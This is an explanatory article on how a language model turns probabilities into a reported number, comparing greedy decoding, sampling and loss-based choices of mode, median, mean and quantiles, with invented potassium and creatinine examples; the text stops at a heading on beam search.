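# Greedy decoding or sampling when a language model must predict a number

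## How a language model writes a number

A language model can predict a quantity by writing it out. Given a patient's record up to this evening, it can continue the text with tomorrow's potassium level, one piece at a time, as it would continue a sentence. The model assigns probabilities to many possible levels, and someone has to decide which one to report.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable piece of text at every step. Sampling draws each piece at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different numbers, which a user can average, take the median of or report as a range. Im, Oh and Choi (2025), in *LabTOP*, describe a model of intensive-care records that predicts laboratory results. They used greedy decoding instead of sampling because they wanted an accurate value for one particular test, not a simulation of what might happen next. The strength of that reason depends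 on how the model splits a number into pieces and how its probabilities spread over the possible values.

### Probabilities for the next token

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a short run of digits, so a number may take one token or several. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. General-purpose models have tens of thousands of tokens. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,704 for the hospital-record model of that name, from the software company Epic.

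At each position in the text the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, then

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens which actually came next in the training text receive high probability.

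All this concerns one token. The chain rule of probability extends it to a whole number: multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. For a creatinine result of 1.23 mg/dL, in a model that writes digit by digit,

$$P(1.23) = P(1) \times P(.\mid 1) \times P(2 \mid 1.) \times P(3 \mid 1.2)$$

If the four tokens in 1.23 have made-up probabilities of 0.7, 0.99, 0.4 and 0.2, their product is about 0.055. Strictly, the product should also include the probability that the number ends there and a unit or an end marker follows. Without that fifth factor, the result would also cover longer numbers that begin with 1.23, such as 1.234. Repeating the multiplication for every number the model could write gives the probability of each one.

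A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the possible next words, and this list contains no "best" word. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore advises against the common description of a language model as a machine that predicts the best next word. Choosing a word is a separate decision, with its own standard of success.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

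Greedy decoding, also called top-1 decoding, appends the most probable next token to the text, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until the number ends. It involves no chance. Each step maximises the probability of the next token, regardless of the effect on the probability of the whole number.

Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1. The line is cut into one piece per token, each as long as its token's probability, and the piece the dart hits determines the next token. A token with probability 0.45 has the longest piece if every other token is less probable, but the dart still misses it 55 times in 100. Greedy decoding always chooses the token with the longest piece. Software often gets the same result as the dart by adding a particular kind of random noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the largest total. Greedy decoding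 is the same procedure without the noise.

In this plain kind of sampling, each draw picks only one token, but by the chain rule, the finished numbers appear with exactly the probabilities the model assigns to them. The creatinine value with probability 0.055 would turn up in about 55 of every 1,000 runs.

Most users do not sample plainly. They first alter the probabilities, and the commonest alteration is temperature, a setting $T$ that divides every score before the softmax:

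$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the most probable token, so a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

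Truncation removes improbable tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, so with $k = 2$ the probabilities of the three tokens above become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold $p$. With $p = 0.8$ it keeps the same two tokens, and with $p = 0.5$ it keeps only the first. The number of tokens top-p keeps can change from step to step, which suits numbers better than a fixed $k$. After the first digit of a potassium result, the model may give almost all the probability to a decimal point, then spread it across many digits at the next step. A $k$ of 3 would rule out at least seven of the ten digits at that step, however probable they were.

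Truncation removes the long tail of implausible tokens from the draw. Aboulalaâ supposes that these tokens hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, and calculates that a text of 500 tokens is then practically certain to contain at least one of them. On the same assumption, the risk for a number of three tokens is only about 9 per cent, but one stray leading digit can make the number absurd. Truncation and low temperature both reduce that risk, but the draws no longer follow the model's own probabilities, so their spread understates the model's uncertainty.

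Users cannot always change these settings. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a default temperature of 1.0, and DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95 for its open model; several leading models now accept only the default setting. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the interface ignores custom values. A user of Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore cannot choose greedy decoding, and can only send the same request several times and compare the answers. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines, as a hospital might, can still choose any of these settings.

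### How digits become tokens

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split numbers differently, so the same number can be a single choice for one model and several successive choices for another. Some tokenisers give every digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models among those that do this. Newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

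In an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), a single-digit tokeniser splits 2718281.828459045 into seventeen tokens, one for each digit and one for the decimal point. A multi-digit tokeniser splits it into seven: 271, 828, 1, the point, 828, 459 and 045. It groups digits from the left and starts again after the point, so −32.7914, an example from *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025), becomes a minus sign, 32, the point, 791 and 4.

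Grouping digits from the left splits 1234 into 123 and 4, and 12345 into 123 and 45, so the token 123 stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, which found that this grouping harms arithmetic and that grouping from the right or splitting into single digits improves it. With single-digit tokens, longer numbers take more tokens. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 99 to 100 adds a token in the tokenisers of Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but not in Llama 3's.

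Both schemes remain in use. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, report that Qwen3 handles digits and decimal points mostly character by character, while Olmo 3 mainly uses groups of three digits, with the decimal point as a separate token. Outsiders may have to infer a closed model's scheme. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports measurements of two of Anthropic's Claude models, made in September 2026 with a service that returns only the number of tokens in a text. As a string of digits grew longer, the count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on to the fortieth, as it would if the digits were grouped in threes from the left. The count doesn't show where the boundaries fall, so the split could still shift as the string grows.

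The tokenization scheme may make no difference for short laboratory values. A potassium of 5.2 takes three tokens (5, the point and 2) under either scheme. But a sodium of 138 takes three tokens in a single-digit model and one in a model with three-digit tokens. The latter selects among 138, 139, 140 and every other candidate in one step.

Models built for hospital records often write a bin, meaning a range of values, instead of digits. Comet, the model in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), represents each laboratory result with two tokens, one for the test and one for the tenth of the distribution the result falls in. Its developers set the boundaries by dividing all the recorded values for a test in a given unit into ten bins with equal numbers of results. Such a model can predict that a potassium result will be in the top tenth, but it does not write a specific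 value such as 5.2.

*How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* (2026) points out that binning fits a token-based model without any change to its architecture. However, binning reduces precision, because all the results in a bin get the same token. The loss is worst at the extremes, where results are rare and an equal-frequency bin has to cover a wide range of values to include a tenth of the data. A mildly raised value can then get the same token as a critical one.

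Nagarathnam and colleagues changed the bins of Epic's model for this reason. Their scheme has 30 bins, with one at each end for the most extreme 0.1 per cent of results and 28 between them. To place the 28, they divided the standard normal distribution (the bell curve) into intervals of equal width between its 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles. They then found the percentile at each boundary and looked up the corresponding value for every test. The middle bins still hold just under 9 per cent of results each, close to the 10 per cent they would hold if results were divided into tenths, so nearly all the extra resolution is in the tails, where a clinician would want it. Other developers may choose a different number of bins; *Representation Before Training* (2026) compares vocabularies with 10, 20, 30 and 100 bins, among others. A bin must be converted back to a value before anyone can read it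 as a potassium level. One way is to draw a value at random from the bin, which works poorly when the bin is wide.

### Digits as a tree of intervals

*Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) treats a choice among bins as a number with a single digit. With ten digit tokens, each added digit multiplies the number of bins by ten, so a model can distinguish 1,000 bins in three steps. A model that chose its bin in one step would need 1,000 different tokens.

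Their illustration uses binary numbers between 0 and 1, where each digit cuts the current interval in half. The digits 0, 1, 1 lead first to the half between 0 and 1/2, then to the quarter between 1/4 and 1/2, and finally to the eighth between 3/8 and 1/2. Writing a number therefore means moving down a tree in which every branch is an interval and each further digit picks a narrower interval inside it. In decimal notation, each digit picks one tenth of the current interval. A creatinine value that begins with 1 and a decimal point lies between 1 and 2. If the next digit is 2, the value lies between 1.2 and 1.3, and if the digit after that is 3, it lies between 1.23 and 1.24. With three-digit tokens, the tree has more branches at each fork and fewer forks on the way to a number.

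The probability of a branch is the total probability of all the values beneath it. If a creatinine model gives a leading 1 a probability of 0.7, that 0.7 covers every value from 1.0 to 1.9. The leading digit's probability alone does not show whether it comes from one very likely value or from many values that are each unlikely. The branches at each depth form a histogram, coarse near the top of the tree and finer below, so a model that trains on numbers with $K$ digits learns $K$ histograms at once.

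In ordinary decimal notation, the first digit alone doesn't determine a number's approximate size. A leading 1 may be the start of 1.2, 12 or 120, depending on the position of the decimal point. For quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, Song and Bahri avoid this ambiguity by having the model write the sign and the power of ten before the digits. This isn't necessary for potassium in mmol/L, because any result a clinician is likely to see has one digit before the decimal point.

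The tree also puts some neighbouring values far apart. The values 3.9 and 4.0 split at the first digit, whereas 4.0 and 4.9 share a branch until the last. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, ignores numerical distance. It depends only on the probability that the model gave to the correct tokens, so when the true result is 4.0, probability misplaced on 4.1 raises the loss as much as probability misplaced on 4.9. The model has to learn from the data that 4.1 is closer than 4.9 to the true result. Song and Bahri found that it can. In their experiments on standard prediction tasks, models that wrote numbers token by token performed as well as models with a conventional numeric output.

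How many digits to write is partly a question of how much data there is. For numbers between 0 and 1 with a smooth true distribution $f$, and a model flexible enough to fit any histogram, Song and Bahri derive the expected squared error of the fitted distribution after $k$ binary digits and $N$ training examples. Leaving out the small terms, it is

$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy + \frac{2^k}{N}$$

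The first term measures the error from approximating a sloping curve with the flat steps of a histogram, and it shrinks by a factor of four with each added digit. The second measures noise, which doubles with each added digit because the same examples are spread over twice as many bins. In a test with 16,384 examples from a truncated bell curve, the best compromise was about five binary digits, or 32 bins. With 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the token-by-token model did better than the formula predicts, while a model that chose among all the bins in one step followed the formula closely. The probable explanation, according to the paper, is that the token-by-token model tends to learn smooth distributions, which makes it less likely to fit the noise.

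### From many values to one

The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to all the values it might output for one case. A point prediction is a single value reported in place of that distribution, usually the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the most probable value. The median is the value at which the probabilities, added from the lowest value upwards, first reach one half. The mean is the average of the values, weighted by their probabilities. All three are equal in a symmetrical distribution with a single peak, but they can differ widely in a lopsided distribution or one with two peaks. The best choice then depends on the loss function, which sets the penalty for each error.

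Calibration and coverage describe how reliable the distribution is. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a probability of 0.2 happen about a fifth of the time. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the true value.

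Suppose a model has read a patient's record and assigns the following probabilities to the next potassium result. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Potassium (mmol/L) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 3.9 | 0.25 |
| 4.0 | 0.15 |
| 5.0 | 0.07 |
| 5.1 | 0.08 |
| 5.2 | 0.10 |
| 5.3 | 0.09 |
| 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 5.5 | 0.05 |

The probabilities add up to 1, and the values fall into two groups with nothing between 4.0 and 5.0. This could describe a patient whose raised potassium will either come down overnight or stay where it is. A model that writes digits singly or in groups of three writes each of these values in three tokens. The middle token is always the decimal point, so only the two digits are uncertain.

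## Choosing which single number to report

The potassium distribution above doesn't determine which value a clinician should see. Im and colleagues chose greedy decoding because they wanted an accurate value, but "accurate" could mean most likely to be exactly right or closest on average, and those can be different numbers. Forecasters of profits, growth and temperature have the same problem. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that users ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some forecasters may report a mean and others a median or a mode.

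A loss function supplies the missing definition. Let $S(x, y)$ be the cost of reporting $x$ when the true result turns out to be $y$. Nobody knows $y$ in advance. To find the expected cost of a report, multiply the cost for each possible result by its probability in the predictive distribution, and add up. The rule is to report the value with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_y P(y)\,S(x, y)$$

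Statisticians call this value the Bayes rule, and language model researchers call the procedure for choosing it minimum Bayes risk decoding. Much of the research on this procedure concerns translation and other writing tasks, where finding the best output means searching a huge set of candidate texts. Finding the best number is easier because, as Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, a simple formula gives it for the common numerical losses.

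### Why each loss has its own best value

Exact-match loss, also called zero-one loss, is 0 if the reported number equals the true result and 1 otherwise. The expected loss from reporting $x$ is therefore $1 - P(x)$, which is lowest at the most probable value, the mode. The size of an error doesn't affect the loss, so if the true result is 4.0, reports of 4.1 and 9.0 both have a loss of 1.

The absolute error of a report $x$ is $|x - y|$, where $y$ is the true result. Raising the report by a small step reduces the error by that step if the true result lies above the report, and increases it by the same step if the result lies below. Raising the report therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering it does so as long as more than half lies below. At the median, neither change reduces the expected error. If $F(x)$ is the probability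 of a result at or below $x$, the expected error changes at the rate $F(x) - (1 - F(x))$ as $x$ increases, which is zero when $F(x) = 1/2$. Only the amount of probability on each side matters, so the median would stay the same if the highest value in the potassium table were 9.5 instead of 5.5.

Under squared error the cost is $(x - y)^2$, so a miss of 1.0 costs a hundred times as much as a miss of 0.1. Write $\mu$ for the mean of the distribution and split the error into two parts, $x - Y = (x - \mu) + (\mu - Y)$. Squaring produces a cross term that averages to zero, because results fall above and below the mean in balance. This leaves

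$$E(x - Y)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (x - \mu)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on the number reported, and the second term is zero when $x = \mu$, so reporting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. Reporting any other number increases that error by the square of its distance from the mean.

Song and Bahri warn that a model that writes digits can have a tiny probability of writing an enormous number, and that a few of these can pull the mean far from the plausible values. If the potassium model gave a garbled value of 520 one chance in a thousand, and scaled down the other probabilities to make room, the mean would rise from 4.5 to 5.0, while the median would stay the same.

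Lukasik and colleagues observe that taking the most probable answer amounts to choosing exact match as the loss. In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) describe this as the simplest way to get a number from a language model. The model generates the most likely string, which is then read as a number. In an example from Lukasik and colleagues, a model reads a product review and predicts its rating from one to five stars. It gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The mode is five stars, although the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of three or lower. The median is three stars, which has an expected absolute error of 1.4 stars, compared with 1.8 for the mode.

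### The potassium table

In the potassium table, the mode is 3.9, with a probability of 0.25. The cumulative probability is 0.40 at 3.9 and 0.55 at 4.0, so the median is 4.0. The mean is 4.5. Each of the three is the best number to report under a different loss function.

| Report (mmol/L) | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 (mode) | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
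| 4.0 (median) | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 (mean) | 0 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The choice greatly affects the squared error but barely affects the absolute error. The two groups of values have nearly equal probability, 0.55 and 0.45, so moving the reported number across the gap between them reduces the expected absolute error from one group by almost as much as it increases the error from the other. The nearly equal split also makes the median sensitive to small changes in probability. If the model shifted 0.06 of its probability from the lower group to the upper one, the median would jump from 4.0 to 5.0, while the mean would rise by only about 0.08.

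The model gives no probability to the mean, 4.5, so a clinician would be wrong to read it as the likely result. The mean has the lowest expected squared error because its largest possible error is 1.0, compared with 1.6 for the mode.

The mean is the right number to report when someone will add the predictions up. Suppose each of 100 patients has a 30 per cent chance of needing one unit of blood tomorrow and otherwise needs none. The mode and the median are zero for every patient, so a blood bank that added up either one would order nothing. The mean is 0.3 units per patient, which adds up to the expected demand of 30 units.

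A median computed on one scale can be converted to another that keeps the values in the same order, but a mean generally cannot. For example, the logarithm of the median creatinine is the median of the logarithms, up to the choice between two middle values. When a model writes bins that keep the order of the values, the bin where the cumulative probability first reaches one half therefore contains the median. Averaging the bin numbers does not always give the bin that contains the mean.

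### Naming the loss before comparing predictions

A good forecaster can score worse than a bad one when the reported value doesn't match the loss. Gneiting showed this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the statistician, knew how the simulation worked and always reported the true mean. The optimist always reported 5, and the pessimist always reported 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97.

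The median of the price distribution was less than half its mean, so the mean was too high a forecast for absolute error. Gneiting then added a forecaster who knew what the statistician knew and also knew the loss in advance. This forecaster reported the median for absolute error and scored 0.86.

Scoring by percentage error can change the best number to report in ways few users expect. For the potassium table, dividing the absolute error by the true result leaves the best report at 4.0. Dividing it by the prediction moves the best report to 5.0, because a larger prediction makes the same absolute error a smaller percentage. Gneiting cites surveys in which between 44 and 52 per cent of businesses used the version that divides by the true value, and warns that this version favours severe underestimates.

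Gneiting recommends either announcing the loss before anyone makes a prediction, or asking for a particular feature of the distribution, such as the mean, and scoring it with a loss under which that feature is the best report. Statisticians call such a loss consistent for the feature. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies the idea to simulated forecasters that predict how long an event will take to happen. Absolute error ranked the forecasters properly when they reported medians, but it is not a consistent loss for means.

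If a developer compares greedy answers with averages of samples by squared error, the averages have an advantage that does not come from better knowledge of the patient, since both may come from the same distribution.

### When one direction costs more

Overestimates and underestimates rarely do equal harm. Suppose each unit of underestimation costs $c_u$ and each unit of overestimation costs $c_o$. The argument for the median still works, with prices attached. Raising the report by a small step adds $c_o$ per unit if the result lies below it, which has probability $F(x)$, and saves $c_u$ per unit if the result lies above it, which has probability $1 - F(x)$. The two balance when

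$$F(x) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

The $\alpha$-quantile is the value at which $F(x)$ reaches $\alpha$, so the best number to report is the $\alpha$-quantile with $\alpha = c_u/(c_u + c_o)$. When $c_u = c_o$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the best number to report is the median.

If underestimating potassium is four times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, then $\alpha = 4/5 = 0.8$. The probabilities in the table add up to exactly 0.80 at 5.2, so 5.2 is the best value to report, though anything up to 5.3 does equally well. If overestimating by 1 mmol/L counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.88 for 5.2, 1.65 for the mean, 2.27 for the median and 2.47 for the mode.

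Clinicians are more likely to attach these losses to a decision. Suppose a ward responds to any potassium above 5.0 and assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 4 to a missed high result. The model gives a probability of 0.38 to results above 5.0. Staying silent then has an expected loss of 4 × 0.38 = 1.52, while raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.62, the probability that it is false. Raising the alarm has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a high result exceeds one fifth.

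Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues show in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) that this is the same problem as choosing a quantile. Apart from ties, the probability of a result above a threshold exceeds $1 - \alpha$ exactly when the $\alpha$-quantile is above that threshold. The report of 5.2 triggers the alarm because it is above 5.0, whereas the mode, median and mean are all below 5.0 and would not trigger it. If another ward has the same cost ratio but responds only above 5.4, the same report correctly triggers no alarm there. Ehm and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every loss for which the $\alpha$-quantile is the best report is a weighted mixture of these threshold costs. The loss that grows in proportion to the error weights all thresholds equally.

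The form of the loss matters as well as the ratio. If the loss grows with the square of the error, and is still four times as large for an underestimate as for an overestimate of the same size, the best number to report is a quantity called an expectile. For the potassium table it is about 4.9, just under the ward's threshold.

A quantile should be labeled as one, because a reader who sees only 5.2 will take it for the expected result, when the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the result will be 5.2 or lower.

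*The Bayesian Way* (2025) says that it is often hard to get a meaningful loss function from an expert, and that most analysts fall back on the mean, median or mode. It defends these defaults as reasonable, especially when the distribution is symmetric and has one peak, but the potassium distribution has neither property. A rough ratio of how bad underestimation is compared with overestimation may be enough to choose a number. For every ratio above about 1.2 to 1, the matching quantile of this distribution lies between 5.0 and 5.5, so anyone who thinks underestimation is even moderately worse should report a value from the upper group.

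### One random draw

A single random sample is a poor point prediction, even when the distribution it comes from is correct.

A correct distribution is one from which the true result behaves like a random draw. The true result $Y$ and the sampled value $\hat{Y}$ are then two independent draws with the same mean $\mu$ and the same variance. Their difference is $(Y - \mu) - (\hat{Y} - \mu)$, and since the draws are independent, the cross term again averages to zero when we square it:

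$$E(Y - \hat{Y})^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(\hat{Y}) = 2\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

The mean has an expected squared error of $\text{Var}(Y)$, and one random draw has exactly twice that. Half of the draw's error comes from uncertainty about the patient and half from the randomness of sampling. For the potassium table, the variance is 0.4525, so a single draw has an expected squared error of 0.905, which is worse than the mode's 0.81. A draw also does worse on the other two losses, with an expected absolute error of 0.72 and an exact match to the true result only 14 per cent of the time.

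The result appears in several fields. *Extending Model-x Framework to Missing Data* (2022) proves it for a single number in three lines. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024), which is about restoring damaged images, credits it to a 2018 paper by Blau and Michaeli. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) proves it for recovering a hidden matching.

Averaging several draws quickly reduces the extra error from sampling. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) proves that the average of $P$ independent draws has an expected squared error of $(P + 1)/P$ times the minimum. With two draws the factor is 1.5, which brings the potassium error down to 0.68, below the median's 0.70. With sixteen draws the factor is 1.06.

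No real model has exactly the right distribution. If the model's mean is $m$ and its variance is $s^2$, while the true ones are $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of a draw is

$$\sigma^2 + (m - \mu)^2 + s^2$$

Reporting the model's mean removes the last term and leaves the other two. So on squared error a draw is always worse than the mean, whether the model is good or bad. A very confident model has a small $s^2$ and loses little by sampling, but its confidence does not correct a wrong mean.

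Even so, the mode is not a safe substitute. In the star-rating example, the mode of five stars has an expected squared error of 6.0, compared with 5.5 for one random draw and 2.8 for the mean of 3.2 stars. The mode does worse than a draw whenever it lies more than one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from the mean. The median at worst matches a draw on expected squared error, because it never lies more than one standard deviation from the mean.

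A single sample is still useful for simulation. A plausible continuation of a patient's record needs a sampled potassium value, such as 3.9 or 5.2, rather than the mean of 4.5. Im and colleagues distinguished simulation from reporting a prediction. Their reason rules out reporting a single sample, but it isn't by itself grounds for choosing greedy decoding over a median or a mean.

### When the most probable value is the right one

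The mode is the right number to report when a slightly wrong answer is no better than a very wrong one. Copying is the clearest case. Suppose someone asks a model for the last creatinine in a patient's record, and the model assigns probability 0.9 to 1.23 and 0.1 to 7.23, a number from a different line. The mean is 1.83, which appears nowhere in the record.

Arithmetic with one correct answer is similar. If a model computing 24 × 17 assigns a probability of 0.7 to 408 and 0.3 to 418, the mean is 411, which is wrong. Sampling can still help through majority voting, where a user samples several worked solutions and keeps the most common final answer. Lukasik and colleagues note that this improves results on arithmetic and reasoning problems. The aim is still to find the mode of the final answers, which greedy decoding doesn't always reach.

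The mode is also the right choice for unordered categories, even when they are coded as numbers. If a hospital codes the blood groups from 1 to 4, the average of groups 1 and 3 is group 2, a different blood group. The median is meaningless too, because the order of the codes is arbitrary. If some confusions do more harm than others, as they would with blood groups, the general rule still applies, which is to assign a loss to each confusion and choose the category with the lowest expected loss.

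Some users would accept a near miss and treat all larger errors as equally wrong. For example, they might count a report within 0.1 of the true potassium as correct. The best report is then the value with the most probability within 0.1 of it. In the potassium table this is 3.9, which would count as correct 55 per cent of the time. Gneiting describes a version of this rule for survival times by Henderson, Jones and Stare, who argue that most people would accept a prediction of two months if death occurred between about one and four months.

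The most common reason to accept the mode is that reporting it instead of the mean or median makes little or no difference. If a model predicts a sodium level of 137 with probability 0.2, 138 with probability 0.5 and 139 with probability 0.3, the mode and median are both 138 and the mean is 138.1. Reporting the mode instead of the mean raises the expected squared error from 0.49 to 0.50. When a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the mode, median and mean are equal, and that value minimizes the expected value of any loss that depends only on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows. Gneiting traces results of this kind to a 1969 paper by Granger.

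Larger models may be in this position more often. Lukasik and colleagues found that the advantage of choosing the value to suit the loss shrank as models grew, sometimes alongside narrower predictions. But if an overconfident model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong value, the mode, median and mean will agree and all be wrong.

The mode also depends on how finely the model divides the scale, while the mean and median depend on this only slightly. In the potassium example, the most probable single value is 3.9. But grouping the values into whole units makes 5.0 to 5.9 the most probable range, with a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for 3.0 to 3.9. A model with wide bins and a model that writes digits could therefore represent the same distribution and have modes more than 1 mmol/L apart.

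When the possible values are discrete, as they are for any model that writes a fixed number of digits, exact match is essentially the only loss for which the mode is the best report. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) extends this result to whole-number outcomes with a tolerance on either side. For values on a continuous scale, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no loss makes the mode the best report, even if the distribution is smooth and has a single peak. Their proof starts from a flat distribution, where a slight bump can make any point the mode. Two nearly identical distributions can therefore have modes far apart, and no expected loss can reliably distinguish them. For potassium reported to one decimal place, the mode is well defined, but small differences in probability can change it.

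### When no single number will do

Sometimes any single number would be misleading. If a model gives a 55 per cent chance that a potassium result will be 3.8 to 4.0 and a 45 per cent chance that it will be 5.0 to 5.5, reporting 3.9 leaves out the substantial chance of a higher result, reporting 5.2 leaves out the larger chance of a normal one, and 4.5 is in neither range. Reporting both ranges with their probabilities is more informative.

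A single number also fails when different errors are worse for different readers. A pharmacist deciding whether to continue a potassium supplement mainly needs to avoid an underestimate, while a doctor about to give a drug that lowers potassium mainly needs to avoid an overestimate. If each considers the dangerous error four times as bad as the other, the pharmacist needs the 0.8-quantile, 5.2, and the doctor needs the 0.2-quantile, 3.9. The model's developer may not know which of them will read the prediction.

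When a model predicts several related quantities, the best single value for each, chosen separately, may form a combination to which the model assigns low probability. This can happen with potassium and creatinine if high values of one tend to accompany high values of the other. A decision that depends on both requires their joint distribution, which can be estimated, for example, by sampling continuations of the whole record.

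A developer can't always fix the problem by choosing a better summary, either. A clinician might reasonably ask how high the potassium would be, on average, in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Gneiting proved that, for distributions in general, no loss function makes this average the best number to report. A developer could calculate it, but could not use average scores to tell which of two models predicted it better.

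Gneiting thinks forecasts should ideally be whole distributions, but that people still use single values to make decisions, meet reporting requirements and communicate easily, and out of tradition. Some institutions compromise by reporting several values. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler note that the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* gives the mean, median and mode of its forecasts. For the potassium table, those would be 4.5, 4.0 and 3.9. A reader could tell from the spread between them that the distribution is lopsided, but not that it has two peaks with nothing in between.

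## What greedy decoding returns, and how repeatable it is

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable number. In the potassium distribution, the first token is a digit, and its probability is the total for all the values that begin with it: 0.40 for 3, 0.15 for 4 and 0.45 for 5. Greedy decoding therefore writes 5, then the decimal point, then 2, the most probable digit at that position. The result, 5.2, has a probability of 0.10, while the mode, 3.9, has a probability of 0.25.

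A single random draw does better than 5.2 on all three loss functions from the previous section. Answering 5.2 gives an expected squared error of 0.94, compared with 0.905 for a draw, and an expected absolute error of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for a draw. It matches the true result exactly 10 per cent of the time, while a draw does so 14 per cent of the time.

The number 5.2 also appeared earlier as the 0.8-quantile, the best report for someone who considers underestimation four times as bad as overestimation. The match is a coincidence, because greedy decoding ignores how bad each kind of error is. It would give the same 5.2 to a doctor who most wants to avoid an overestimate.

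### When greedy decoding misses the mode

If one value has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding always returns it, because that value's next token has a probability above one half at every step. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most probable value only when no value has more than half.

The mildest case is a single peak that straddles a digit boundary. Suppose a model gives sodium levels of 138 to 142 mmol/L the probabilities 0.18, 0.28, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12, and writes one digit at a time. The mode is 139, but after the leading 1, the digit 3 has a total probability of 0.46 and 4 has 0.54, so greedy decoding writes 140. An error of 1 mmol/L hardly matters here. When a distribution has one peak and all the numbers have the same length, greedy decoding returns either the mode or the first value past a digit boundary on one side of it.

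When the distribution has several peaks, the error can be much larger. In the potassium example it is 1.3 mmol/L, because the most probable first digit belongs to the other group of values.

Greedy decoding can return a number further from the most probable one when the possible answers differ in length. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, can be anywhere from below 1 to several hundred mg/L. Suppose a model gives 8 a probability of 0.40, 12 a probability of 0.20, and 110, 115 and 118 probabilities of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.12. With one token per digit, greedy decoding starts with 1, because the numbers starting with 1 have a total probability of 0.60, against 0.40 for 8. It then picks a second 1, because the numbers starting with 11 total 0.40, against 0.20 for 12. The most probable third digit is 5, so the model writes 115, which has less than half the probability of 8.

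A model with three-digit tokens would avoid both errors. It chooses among 8, 12 and 115 in one step, so greedy decoding returns 8, and likewise 139 for sodium. It would still write 5.2 for potassium, because the decimal point separates the two digits. If the hospital stored potassium in tenths, as 39 or 52, the same model would write 39. Models that write a bin for each result choose it with a single token, so greedy decoding always returns their most probable bin. Song and Bahri's notation puts the power of ten before the digits, so greedy decoding chooses the order of magnitude first.

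The most probable string can also differ from the most probable value, because a model can write the same value in two ways. Suppose a model gives "3.9" a probability of 0.25, "4.0" 0.15 and "4" 0.12. The value 4 is the mode, with a total probability of 0.27, but "3.9" is the most probable string.

### Beam search and scoring whole numbers

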